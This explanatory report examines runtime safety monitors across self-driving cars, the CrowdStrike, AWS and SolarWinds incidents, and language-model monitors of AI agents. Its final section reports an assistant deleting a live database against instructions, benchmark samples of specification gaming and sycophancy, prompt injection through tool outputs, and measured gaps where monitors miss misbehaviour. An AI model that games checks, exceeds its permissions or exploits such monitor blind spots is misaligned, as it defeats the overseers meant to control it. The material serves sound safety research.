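The experiment used 2,400 scenarios, built from 150 starting points and four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each combination. The default traffic was 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the harder levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. The network from each stage of training first drove every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination.

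The researchers then replayed the same actions with the monitor. If they had simply driven the routes again, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the original hazard. They therefore let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash, and counted any earlier alert as a false alarm. The results in default traffic were:

| Stage of training | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
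|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the driver's crash rate without the monitor fell by 42%, but its crash rate with the monitor rose slightly. The same thing happened at all four traffic levels. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the stage 5 driver crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 driver when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did. Averaged over all traffic levels, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. An engineer who assumed that coverage had not changed since stage 2 would have predicted about 0.107, which is 39% too low.

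Terrosi and colleagues explain that the stage 2 driver happened to be prone to crashes that the monitor could prevent. With more training, the driver learned to handle many of those situations itself, and a larger share of the remaining crashes were too hard for the monitor to prevent. This is plausible, but it remains an inference because they do not break the crashes down by type. The small rise in default traffic could also be due to chance, since each stage had at most 600 crashes there, but the fall in coverage is much too large to be.

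The monitor did make the car safer at every stage, and the car with the monitor was much safer at stage 5 than at stage 1. The simulated car was also very immature. Even the best version crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres on its own in default traffic, and the much rarer failures of a commercial car may follow a different pattern. Terrosi and colleagues therefore claim only to have proved that the effect can occur. They do not say whether it is common in real cars, but argue that a safety case can't assume it is rare.

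The experiment also favoured the monitor, because the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them. It raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of the time steps when the car was safe. The simulation ran at ten steps a second, so even the lower rate averages one false alarm every 25 seconds, though a single alarm may last several steps. On a real road, braking that often would risk rear-end collisions. A better driver could make this worse by learning bold manoeuvres that are safe unless the monitor brakes partway through.

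Engineers therefore have to test the driver and the monitor together after every change to the driver. Guerin and colleagues likewise warn that a monitor's measured performance holds only for the model and operating conditions in the test. This repeated testing removes much of the saving that a separate monitor was supposed to bring, particularly for companies that retrain their software often. Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether using the monitor's alarms to train the driver would reduce coverage further. It might well, since the driver would learn to avoid the failures that the monitor detects.

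### Whether safety should rest on the monitor or the model

Engineers who build these systems disagree about how much the safety case should depend on a monitor. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people with experience of machine learning in critical products, mainly in the car and telecommunications industries, for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*. Some said that existing safety standards suit machine learning badly, so companies often rely on a conventional monitor for safety. This is attractive because ISO 26262 lets engineers assign an entire demanding requirement to the monitor.

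One interviewee, who develops sensor and perception functions, objected that safety had "moved from the model to the monitor" when it should come from the two together. Others described practical problems with relying on monitors:

- Five interviewees had trouble defining what the monitor should check, such as how high a network's confidence score must be before anyone can trust its classification.
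- Some could not see inside the network they had to monitor, in one case because the supplier would not reveal the details.
- Computers in cars have little capacity to spare, so a monitor may need its own device.
- A second opinion can reject correct detections as well as wrong ones.

Ten interviews can't show how widespread these views are, but the experiment by Terrosi and colleagues supports the objection. When a monitor misses a quarter or more of dangerous failures, the accident rate depends heavily on how often and how the model fails. A safety case for such a car therefore needs evidence about the model as well as the monitor. Relying on the monitor is much easier to justify for the drone, because a monitor that knows the drone's position can detect every approach to the boundary, whatever the AI did to cause it.

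### What manufacturers do now

Car companies disagree partly about how much of the driving to give to a single neural network. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that the British company Wayve trains one network for the whole driving task, and that Tesla scrapped its older code for a similar design. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that separate modules had been much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". He was talking about the driving system, but his point also applies to a monitor, because its designers have to decide in advance what counts as acceptable driving.

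Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, considers a single network too risky on its own. Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate, or produce false output (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a "hard backstop", a separate monitor on board each car that checks every path the driving software proposes against fixed limits based on physics and traffic law.

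This monitor is based on AI, so it is not the simple, conventionally assured kind that Bloomfield and Rushby want as the last layer. Even if its limits are simple, the monitor needs an accurate picture of the road to apply them. Waymo does not say in its post whether the monitor builds its own picture or shares the driving software's. If they share one, neither can respond to a pedestrian who is missing from it.

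Waymo's cars combine cameras, lidar and radar, which helps when fog or heavy rain obscures the cameras. Uber's car in Tempe also had all three. Its sensors detected the woman in time, but the software failed to interpret what they detected.

Waymo also uses an AI "Critic" to find bad driving in simulation and in recordings from the road, so that the driving software does not evaluate itself. But according to Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all build on the same underlying AI model. The company presents this as a strength, because improving the shared model can benefit all three. Sharing a model may also give them the same blind spots, in which case the Critic would miss some of the driving software's mistakes.

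Waymo says its safety data show that its cars are already making roads safer. More than 200 million driverless miles are substantial evidence about the car as a whole, but they don't measure how much the onboard monitor contributes. Waymo's 2026 post gives no figures for the monitor's coverage or false alarms. Because the company continually retrains its driving software, it would have to measure both again with each new version.

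## CrowdStrike, AWS and SolarWinds: monitoring software that did the damage

A reactor's monitor can stay the same for years because the reactor does, but monitors that protect office computers and cloud services have to keep up with attackers who change their methods and with servers that are added and removed all day. In July 2024 CrowdStrike's monitor crashed millions of the computers it was protecting, and in October 2025 one at AWS took working servers out of service. In 2020 attackers hid a back door in SolarWinds' monitoring software and reached thousands of organisations through it.

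### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security product that monitors a computer for signs of an attack and can block a program before it does harm. On Windows, part of Falcon runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. There it can detect programs starting and files changing, and it loads early enough to catch malware that launches before ordinary programs do. This partly meets two of Anderson's requirements, since the monitor observes most of what happens and ordinary malware has trouble tampering with it. But if kernel code tries to read an invalid memory address, the whole computer crashes, whereas Windows can close an ordinary program that does the same and keep running.

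CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the program go through long internal tests and Microsoft's certification. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends small files of detection rules so the monitor can recognise a new kind of attack without a code change. Each rule fills in a template, a list of fields to compare with activity on the computer. A field can hold a specific pattern or a wildcard, which matches anything.

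In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a template for attacks that misuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. The file that defined the template listed 21 fields, but the code that fed it supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for five months, because every rule had a wildcard in the last field and the program never needed the missing value. Then:

1. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which had a specific pattern in field 21.
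2. At the next relevant event on each computer, the program looked for the 21st value in a list of 20.
3. It did not check the length of the list, so it took whatever came next in memory and treated it as an address.
4. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

Because the monitor loads whenever Windows starts, restarting did not necessarily help. ilSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* describes blue error screens and continual restarts. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos*. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices belonged to companies that run critical services. Ten days later, CrowdStrike said about 99% of its Windows monitors were back online.

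### Why the tests missed it

CrowdStrike had tested the template manually, with 12 automated test cases, and with a stress test, then released several rules that used it, all without trouble. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in field 21, so any number of similar cases would also have passed.

Another program, the Content Validator, checked each new file before release against the template's definition, which listed 21 fields. The tool for writing rules relied on the same definition, so the new rule passed, although the program on customers' computers could not handle it. This was a common-cause failure, because the same wrong number led the rule's authors to write a faulty rule and the validator to accept it. Running the new rule in the program that would interpret it could have exposed the mistake, but CrowdStrike did not require this for every rule.

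CrowdStrike stresses that these files are configuration data, not code. That is correct, but it did not protect customers, because data can determine which parts of a program run. A technician who raises the trip temperature of the restaurant kitchen's heat detector does not alter its mechanism, but may leave the kitchen unprotected. The tests for Microsoft's certification used the rule files that existed at the time, so they covered a combination of code and data that the next file would change.

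Configuration data therefore needs the same precautions as code. CrowdStrike has since adopted several:

- Its build tools compare the number of fields in each template's definition with the number of values the code supplies.
- Automated tests put a specific pattern in every field.
- Each new rule gets its own test before release.
- New rules go to a small group of machines first, and then to larger groups if nothing goes wrong.

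CrowdStrike also added the missing length check, which stops the program from reading past the end of the list even if a bad file gets through. The fault arose where two parts made different assumptions about each other, as in the verified systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined.

Releasing the file in stages would probably have made the largest difference. If it had gone first to 1% of the 8.5 million machines and engineers had stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. Staging suited the July fault because it crashed machines almost immediately. A fault triggered only by a rare event could pass through every stage. Each pause also leaves the remaining computers without the new rule while an attack may be spreading.

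### Moving security products out of the kernel

By July 2025 CrowdStrike had given Falcon a way to recover from its own failures. *One Year Later* (CrowdStrike, 2025) describes a function that detects when a computer keeps crashing and automatically switches it to safe mode. This function is a second monitor that checks the first, and its task is much easier because it has to recognise only repeated crashes. Customers can also set different update schedules for test machines and critical systems, or keep a machine on a particular set of rules.

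Microsoft also tightened its requirements for other security companies. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports that these companies must release updates gradually and monitor each stage. Microsoft was also preparing to let security products run in user mode, where ordinary applications run. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview for security companies.

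The finished platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next*. Windows itself now monitors files, processes, the registry (its database of settings) and some other system objects, and reports events to the security product. The product determines what to block, and Windows blocks it. If a product or one of its rules causes trouble at startup, Windows has ways to recover.

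Few customers have benefited yet. Sophos and Bitdefender planned to release their first compatible products at the end of 2026. CrowdStrike planned to follow in early 2027, as did Microsoft, though only with a preview version of Defender. Alex Ionescu, CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer, said the platform would "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection, which suggests that CrowdStrike does not intend to move Falcon out of the kernel soon.

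ilSoftware.it points out that a security program moved out of the kernel into user mode can still hang, slow the computer down or apply a wrong rule. A rule that blocks a harmless but essential program could stop people from working. But Windows should be easier to recover, because the kernel would keep running.

### The case for deep access and fast updates

CrowdStrike maintains that kernel access "remains critical". In *One Year Later*, CrowdStrike argues that attackers get into the kernel by exploiting some of the tens of thousands of legitimate drivers (programs that run in the kernel, often to operate hardware). An attacker with more privileges than the monitor may be able to hide from it or switch it off. Sophos lists five kernel drivers in its product: two for files and processes, two for network traffic, and one that Windows requires before a product can register as antivirus software.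 Microsoft does not mention network traffic among the areas the first release of its platform covers, so a company that intercepts that traffic may still need drivers.

Security monitors also need quick updates because, unlike reactor protection systems, they face attackers who study them and change their methods to avoid detection. A monitor that engineers analysed completely and then left unchanged for a year might have very few faults and still miss most new attacks.

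These are good reasons for some kernel code and for frequent new rules, but they do not excuse the July outage. A length check takes almost no time, and a trial run of a new rule need not take long. A monitor also does not have to run entirely in the kernel. A small part could collect events and carry out decisions there, while the complicated part that changes every day runs outside. Microsoft's platform divides the work this way. It is still unclear whether the outside part gets enough information quickly enough to stop an attack.

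CrowdStrike and Microsoft both have a commercial interest in whether security software runs inside the kernel. CrowdStrike markets its product on the depth of its protection, while Microsoft sells a competing product and controls the interface its competitors would depend on outside the kernel. CrowdStrike says it will adopt features outside the kernel when they are at least as effective, secure and fast as those inside. Independent tests of the new products against real attacks would help settle the question.

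### Health checks that removed working servers

CrowdStrike's monitor failed because of a fault of its own, whereas a monitor at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, went wrong because of problems in the network around it. AWS's Network Load Balancer spreads each customer's traffic across several servers. The monitor regularly checks the load balancer's own machines and the servers behind them, and removes any that fail from the list of addresses that receive traffic.

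AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the trouble to a database service in northern Virginia, whose address disappeared late on 19 October 2025. Three independent copies of a program kept the address record up to date. AWS had designed the program to have minimal dependencies, but the copies could still interfere with each other. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but ran so slowly that the check was out of date when it wrote the plan. It replaced a newer plan with an older one, which another copy then deleted during a clean-up, leaving the record empty.

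AWS restored the address at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, but the systems that set up new servers had fallen behind. From about 5:30 a.m. they were working through a backlog of network settings, and the health-check system began to bring new servers into service before their settings had fully arrived. The consequences built on each other:

1. Some health checks failed although the machines they tested were working.
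2. The monitor removed those machines from the address list, then restored them when the next check succeeded.
3. The constant switching overloaded the monitor and delayed its checks.
4. The delays triggered an automatic response that moves traffic away from a whole zone, a separate group of data centres, so still more working capacity went out of service.
5. Connections failed for customers whose remaining machines could not carry the load.

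AWS detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic response, which brought all the working machines back and ended the connection errors. They left it off until 2:09 p.m. The failed checks had also caused AWS to shut down servers used by Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs. AWS could not easily replace them because launches of new servers were still impaired.

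A missing reply to a health check may mean that the server, the network or the monitor has failed. Treating a missing reply as a server failure is sensible for a car throttle, where a false alarm only cuts the engine's power. With a load balancer, each false alarm pushes traffic onto the remaining machines. If three zones each run at 60% of capacity and the monitor removes one, the other two run at 90% and customers may notice nothing. If it removes two, the last zone receives 180% of its capacity, and at least four in nine requests fail.

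The number of alarms is itself evidence about their cause. If one server in 1,000 is down at any moment and servers fail independently, the chance that ten or more out of 100 are down together is:

100! / (10! × 90!) × 0.001¹⁰ × 0.999⁹⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷

The formula gives the chance of exactly ten, but the chance of more is too small to change the result. Ten simultaneous failures therefore almost certainly have a shared cause. That cause might be a power cut, in which case the monitor is right, or a network fault that makes healthy servers look dead. The health checks alone may not be enough to tell which.

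AWS plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove automatically when checks fail. This remedy does not require the monitor to tell real failures from false alarms. During a real power cut, the limit could leave some traffic going to dead servers, so AWS is accepting a few more missed failures to prevent the worst false alarms.

### When an attacker controls the update

SolarWinds sells a network-monitoring product called Orion. To monitor an organisation's servers and network equipment, Orion needs connections to them and often their passwords. Attackers got into the system SolarWinds used to compile Orion. While the system compiled Orion, the attackers' software briefly replaced one source file with a version that contained a back door.

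Customers received the back door between March and June 2020 in routine updates digitally signed by SolarWinds. The company told US regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The White House later said that the attackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security company FireEye, itself a victim, uncovered the operation in December 2020, and the US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

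The signature proved that the update came from SolarWinds, but not that it was safe. Reading Orion's stored source code would not have revealed the back door either, because the attackers inserted it only while the program was being built. The complete analysis that Anderson wanted would therefore have to cover the tools and people that produce each update, even for a very small monitor.

A similar attack in March 2026 hit Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for known security flaws. Trivy usually examines software before release, so it is not strictly a monitor, but it often runs where companies keep the passwords and keys they need to build and publish their products. According to Aqua's own account, *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers used a configuration mistake to steal an access token in late February. Aqua replaced its credentials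 on 1 March but missed some, which still worked.

On 19 March the attackers used this remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also altered a companion tool that runs Trivy automatically. Users select a version of this tool by a tag, a label that its publisher can move from one copy of the code to another. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags to malicious copies, so many companies ran the new code without changing anything. About half of the 204-line malicious script stole passwords and keys, and the other half ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

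Aqua contained this attack in about three hours, but the attackers returned on 22 March and published two more malicious versions. Docker, which hosts ready-to-run copies of software, warned of stolen credentials in *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026). The warning covered customers who had downloaded affected copies during a period of more than three days. The Apache Software Foundation reported in *Initial Report on Trivy Security Incident* that a small number of its projects used the companion tool.

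Aqua Security found no evidence that the attack affected its commercial products. It builds them on separate systems and adds new Trivy code only after a delay and a security review, so the malicious version never reached them. Aqua has an interest in this conclusion, though it worked with an outside firm on the investigation. It advises users of the free tools to specify the exact copy of the code by a fingerprint calculated from its contents, because an attacker can't make that fingerprint point to different code.

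Delayed updates helped Aqua's commercial customers because somebody discovered the attack within hours. Delay would have been a poor defence against the SolarWinds back door, which went unnoticed for about nine months. A customer who waited that long to install every update would also have been nine months behind on security fixes.

### Privilege, updates, dependencies and stopping

A shorter program would not necessarily have prevented any of these failures. Four other properties had more to do with the damage.

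| Property | CrowdStrike's Falcon | AWS's health checks | SolarWinds' Orion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Runs in the kernel | Could remove servers and whole zones | Had access to equipment across the network |
| Updates | Released new rules without stages | Not a known factor | Spread the back door for months |
| Dependencies | Relied on a wrong template definition | Relied on the network that was in trouble | Relied on the supplier's build system |
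| Effect of the failure | Crashed the computer | Removed working capacity | Let attackers in while monitoring continued |

The more privilege a monitor has, the more harm it can do when it goes wrong. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula for risk per hour, privilege affects c₂, the harm from a false alarm. Removing half the code from a kernel monitor might remove half its faults, but any that remained could still crash the computer. Moving the same code out of the kernel might leave every fault in place but make most of them much less serious.

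Frequent updates undermine the probability of imperfection, which describes one fixed version of a monitor. If each update has a chance q of introducing a dangerous fault, and the chances are independent, then after n updates:

P(at least one dangerous fault introduced) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each update has a one in 10,000 chance (q) of introducing such a fault, a monitor updated once a year has a 0.01% chance of acquiring one that year. The chance rises to 3.6% with daily updates and 31% with ten updates a day. A company that updates this often should expect an occasional bad update and limit the harm it can do, for example by releasing each update in stages.

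AWS's health checks raised false alarms because they relied on the same network settings as the traffic they protected. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, these alarms count toward M₂, the rate of false alarms due to shared mechanisms. A shorter health-check program would not have prevented them, because the settings would still have arrived late.

Designers also have to decide what the monitored component should do if the monitor stops. A hospital may prefer a computer that keeps working for an hour without protection, while a bank may prefer to block payments that nobody can check. Either choice works only if the system detects that the monitor is malfunctioning. During the October outage, AWS's support website relied on another system for account information. AWS had designed the website to bypass that system if its responses failed, but the system returned invalid responses instead,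 so the bypass did not take effect and the website turned away legitimate users. The flight warning computers on the A340 had a similar weakness, because they ignored the backup fuel warning as long as one fuel computer was sending data.

### Google's advice on simple alerts

Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book on how the company runs its services, recommends simple monitoring for practical reasons. In the monitoring chapter, Rob Ewaschuk argues that the rules that most often catch real incidents should be as simple, predictable and reliable as possible. He distrusts "magic" systems that try to learn thresholds or work out causes automatically. Complicated rules are fragile, and engineers have to maintain them as the service changes.

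Ewaschuk prefers alerts about symptoms that users notice, such as slow responses and errors, to alerts about possible causes. Symptom alerts would also help reveal mistakes by health checks like those at AWS. If users' connection errors rise whenever the monitor removes servers it has judged faulty, the servers were probably working. An alert should also require a person to think, because frequent alerts wear people out. The team that ran Google's Bigtable database once received so many alerts that it spent too much time sorting through them and sometimes missed the few real problems. It temporarily relaxed its performance target and switched off its e-mail alerts, which gave it time to repair the underlying faults.

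Google's alerts can be simple partly because they go to engineers, who can investigate before they act, so a false alarm does little more than wake someone up. Ewaschuk recommends automating any response that needs no thought, but automated responses bring in the privileges and dependencies seen in the AWS case. His rules also deal mostly with accidental failures, whereas an attacker who learns a simple rule can try to stay just below its threshold.

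His suggestion that teams consider deleting rarely used alert rules would be dangerous for many monitors in nuclear power and aviation. He mentions that some teams set the threshold at less than once a quarter. This makes sense for a web service that changes constantly and has frequent, usually mild failures. But the reactor protection system in Zhao and colleagues' example faces about two demands a year, so this rule would make it a candidate for removal.

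## Language models that monitor AI agents

An alert rule for a web service can count slow responses and errors, but some of the most important rules for an AI agent can't be checked by counting. "Do not deceive the user" has no short formal test, because whether a message deceives depends on what the agent did, what the message leaves out and what the user already knows. A program could compare the message "all tests passed" with the test record, but that would catch only one kind of lie.

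Many developers use a language-model monitor, which is a large language model that judges whether another AI system's output or actions are acceptable. They can give it a short rule in plain words, but applying that rule takes a neural network that nobody can analyse completely. The monitor therefore fails Anderson's requirement that the checking mechanism be small enough to analyse. Trust in it has to come mainly from measuring how often it misses violations and raises false alarms.

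### What fixed rules catch

Developers can also restrict an agent with fixed rules. A permission list names the actions the agent may take, and isolation keeps it away from files, accounts and networks it doesn't need. These rules apply the same way every time, whatever the agent writes to justify an action. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. If the assistant's account had lacked permission to delete the database, the assistant could not have done so even if it ignored the instructions.

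Rabanser and colleagues suggest that small verified components could enforce rules on an agent that nobody can verify, for example that it may never delete files outside its working directory. A proof about such a component would hold however the agent behaved.

Fixed rules cover only what somebody thought to name. A ban on deleting a database does not stop an agent from overwriting every record with blanks, and an agent with permission to send e-mail can send a false message. Rules also depend on what the log records. *Agents as Software* (2026) points out that one run of an agent can yield several different logs, and that monitors reading them may disagree about whether the agent broke a rule. For example, a log that records only "e-mail sent" doesn't show whether the message went to an outsider.

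A rule that works on one agent may also fail on another. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that withheld answers that looked wrong, without calling a language model. It took a median of 7 microseconds per run, while the agent's own model took 3.6 seconds. On one model, 85% of the answers withheld by the monitor's best set of checks were wrong, compared with 56% of answers overall. Another set did worse than random choice, partly because its pattern for numbers also matched list numbering and parts of dates. On three other models, the monitor as a whole was no better than withholding answers at random. The study concerned wrong answers rather than harmful actions, but rules that look for surface patterns in harmful actions could fail in the same way.

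### Monitors with the agents' weaknesses

A language-model monitor can respond to failures that nobody listed in advance, but it brings back the problem that each monitor needs another monitor. Rabanser and colleagues warn that monitors built from models inherit the reliability problems of the agents they supervise, "creating a potential regress".

The researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. They repeated each task five times under identical conditions and set the models' deliberate randomness to zero where they could. The agents still often failed at tasks they had solved on another attempt. Small differences in how servers carry out the calculations, such as those caused by other users' requests, can change an answer. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing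 its meaning. Two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability.

Rabanser and colleagues did not test these models as monitors, but a monitor built from one could plausibly approve an action on one run and reject it on the next, or change its verdict if the rule were reworded. Asking the agent to check itself is not a dependable alternative. Recent models were better at estimating how often they succeed, but on the general assistant tasks they were not noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

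The researchers also used a language model to judge whether the agents had broken safety rules, and they list this as a limitation of their study. The alternative was to have people read thousands of long logs, and companies use language-model monitors to avoid that kind of work.

### AutoMonitor-Bench

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, measured how often such monitors are wrong. They collected 3,010 samples in pairs. Each pair has one acceptable and one unacceptable response to the same task, so a monitor can't score well just by recognising risky topics. The samples cover three kinds of misbehaviour:

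- Safety and permission violations include harmful answers and insecure code.
- Sycophancy and bias means giving in to a misleading hint. The researchers kept only cases in which the model had answered correctly without the hint and switched to the wrong answer with it.
- Specification gaming means exploiting a loophole in how somebody scores the task, such as writing a program that returns the answers the tests expect without solving the problem. Two annotators had to agree on each case.

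The study tested 22 models as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open. The monitors missed between less than 10% and about 70% of misbehaviour. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, but the correlation between the two rates was −0.54, which accounts for only about 29% of the variation. Some models were worse than others on both measures, while a few, such as GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast, did comparatively well on both.

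Changing the instructions often had a similar effect to changing the model. The table compares asking the monitor for only a verdict with asking it to quote evidence for any misbehaviour.

| Monitor | Misses, bare verdict | Misses, with evidence | False alarms, bare verdict | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
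| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

Three of the four models missed less but raised more false alarms when they had to quote evidence, although the instructions also told them to be conservative. Yang and colleagues suggest that asking for evidence encouraged the monitors to read too much into harmless text. The fourth model, Qwen3-14B, improved on both measures, so better instructions can sometimes reduce both kinds of error.

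The researchers also tried fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of a task. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 153,581 samples that mixed acceptable responses with misbehaviour that was fairly easy to construct. Training on insecure code alone reduced the monitor's misses on insecure code from 59% to 0%, with only 3% false alarms, but it then missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Training on sycophancy in question answering reduced misses almost everywhere, but the monitor then raised false alarms on 64% to 93% of acceptable responses.

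Even after training on the whole set, the monitor missed 70% of cases of a kind of specification gaming it had not encountered in training, compared with 49% before any training. A model twice the size showed the same pattern. A developer who tested such a monitor only on the kinds of failure used to train it would therefore get a very misleading result.

The benchmark is an imperfect guide to current monitors. Yang and colleagues mostly chose models priced below $10 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text) to keep costs realistic, and most of these models dated from 2025. They also provoked much of the misbehaviour with planted hints, and many of the acceptable responses came from models that had resisted the same hints. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer acceptable responses that are this hard to tell from misbehaviour, so false alarms should be less frequent there.

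### Newer results, and small monitors against large ones

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. In some transcripts, either a user or malicious text in a tool's output was steering the agent towards harm. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

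Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on harm from users and 0.99 on harm from tool outputs. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored only 0.52 on harm from tool outputs, barely better than guessing. What a monitor looks at can therefore matter as much as which model it uses.

Pramod and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which counted an alarm as useful only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it finished carrying out the harmful goal. An earlier alarm interrupts harmless work, and a later one may be useless because nobody can recall stolen data. Despite high scores on whole transcripts, all the monitors did poorly on this measure when the harm came from users. The measure is close to coverage because it requires an alarm while the failure can still be averted. The transcripts were partly artificial, because a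 language model generated the agents' later actions and many of the tools' replies.

A small monitor can sometimes do better than a larger one if it has less to read. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) examines checks on stored logs, which a company might run after changing its rules. One model first turned each log into a short factual record without knowing which rules would matter. A model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) then checked the record against each rule. The researchers compared it with the same model and a 31-billion-parameter model, both reading the full logs. The small model was clearly more accurate with the short record than with the full log on four of eight sets of rules, and there was no significant difference on the other four.

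For rules that required combining several facts, the small model with the short record had an AUC of 0.777 on one set of logs, compared with 0.713 for the large model with the full log. Much of the small model's advantage came from one rule that forbade e-mailing anyone the user had not mentioned. The large model did better on another set of logs, where the rules required counting orders and adding up payments.

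The token saving depends on how often the record is reused. A single check used about 34,000 tokens, slightly more than the 30,000 needed to read the full log, because a model had to write the record first. Eight checks used about a fifth as many tokens as reading the log eight times. The short records often left out the content of messages, so they worked poorly for rules about that content. On some rules that forbade a single action, the reader did better with a list of facts extracted from the log by fixed rules. For some logs, though, that list drew on details missing from the text the other monitors read.

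### Ninety true alarms among ten thousand

Even a monitor that does better than most of those in AutoMonitor-Bench will produce mostly false alarms if harm is rare. Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones:

- true alarms = 100 × 0.90 = 90
- false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- share of alarms that are true = 90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

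A reviewer would find about one harmful action in every 112 alarms. Checking them all would take about 500 hours at three minutes each. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless actions.

A benchmark the size of AutoMonitor-Bench is too small to confirm a false-alarm rate as low as 0.009%. If a monitor raised no false alarms on the benchmark's 1,505 acceptable samples, the formula for failure-free tests would show, with 95% confidence, only that its rate was below about 0.2%, which still allows up to 2,000 false alarms in a million actions. To support a rate of 0.009%, the monitor would have to check about 33,000 acceptable samples without a false alarm.

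The problem grows when a monitor checks a long task at every step. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that gives each step t a safety score s_t and raises an alarm if the score ever falls below a threshold λ. Its false-alarm risk is:

R(λ) = P(s_t < λ at some step t, given that the whole sequence is safe)

Raising λ can only increase this risk, but it reduces misses. If each step of a harmless task had a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the steps were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 steps would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The true figure would probably be lower, because neighbouring steps usually get similar scores. Even so, a per-step false-alarm rate can make a monitor look much less disruptive than it is.

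Pramod and colleagues report how much misuse a monitor catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. This avoids a problem with some common scores, such as F1, which depend on the share of harmful cases in the test as well as on the monitor's errors. That share is far higher in a benchmark than in real use. The researchers set the false-alarm rate at 10% of harmless transcripts, which is useful for comparing monitors but would produce more false alarms than the reviewers of a large service could handle.

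### Two monitors that miss the same things

A developer might add a second monitor to catch harmful actions that the first one misses. Suppose monitors A and B each miss 10% of harmful actions, and either one can raise the alarm. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. But if B misses 60% of what A missed, the pair misses 0.10 × 0.60, or 6%. Out of 100 harmful actions, B then catches four of the ten that A missed, instead of nine.

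An agent and its monitor are likely to make some of the same mistakes because, as with separately written programs, some cases are hard for all of them. Rabanser and colleagues add that language models often share training data and tend to fail in similar ways. They suggest using different models, instructions or designs to make a group of agents more diverse, but how much diversity this adds is still unknown. Using the same model for the agent and its monitor is particularly doubtful, since whatever led the agent to make a mistake may also lead the monitor to approve it.

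Developers can measure the overlap instead of assuming it, but they need many harmful examples. In a test with 500 of them, A would miss about 50, and only those 50 can be used to estimate how often B misses what A misses. If B missed 30 of them, the estimated overlap would be 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. The pair's miss rate could then be from about 4.6% to 7.4%.

Adding monitor B can also add false alarms. If each monitor raises them on 1% of harmless actions, the pair can raise them on up to 2%. In the example with a million actions, adding B would catch four more harmful actions but could add nearly 10,000 false alarms.

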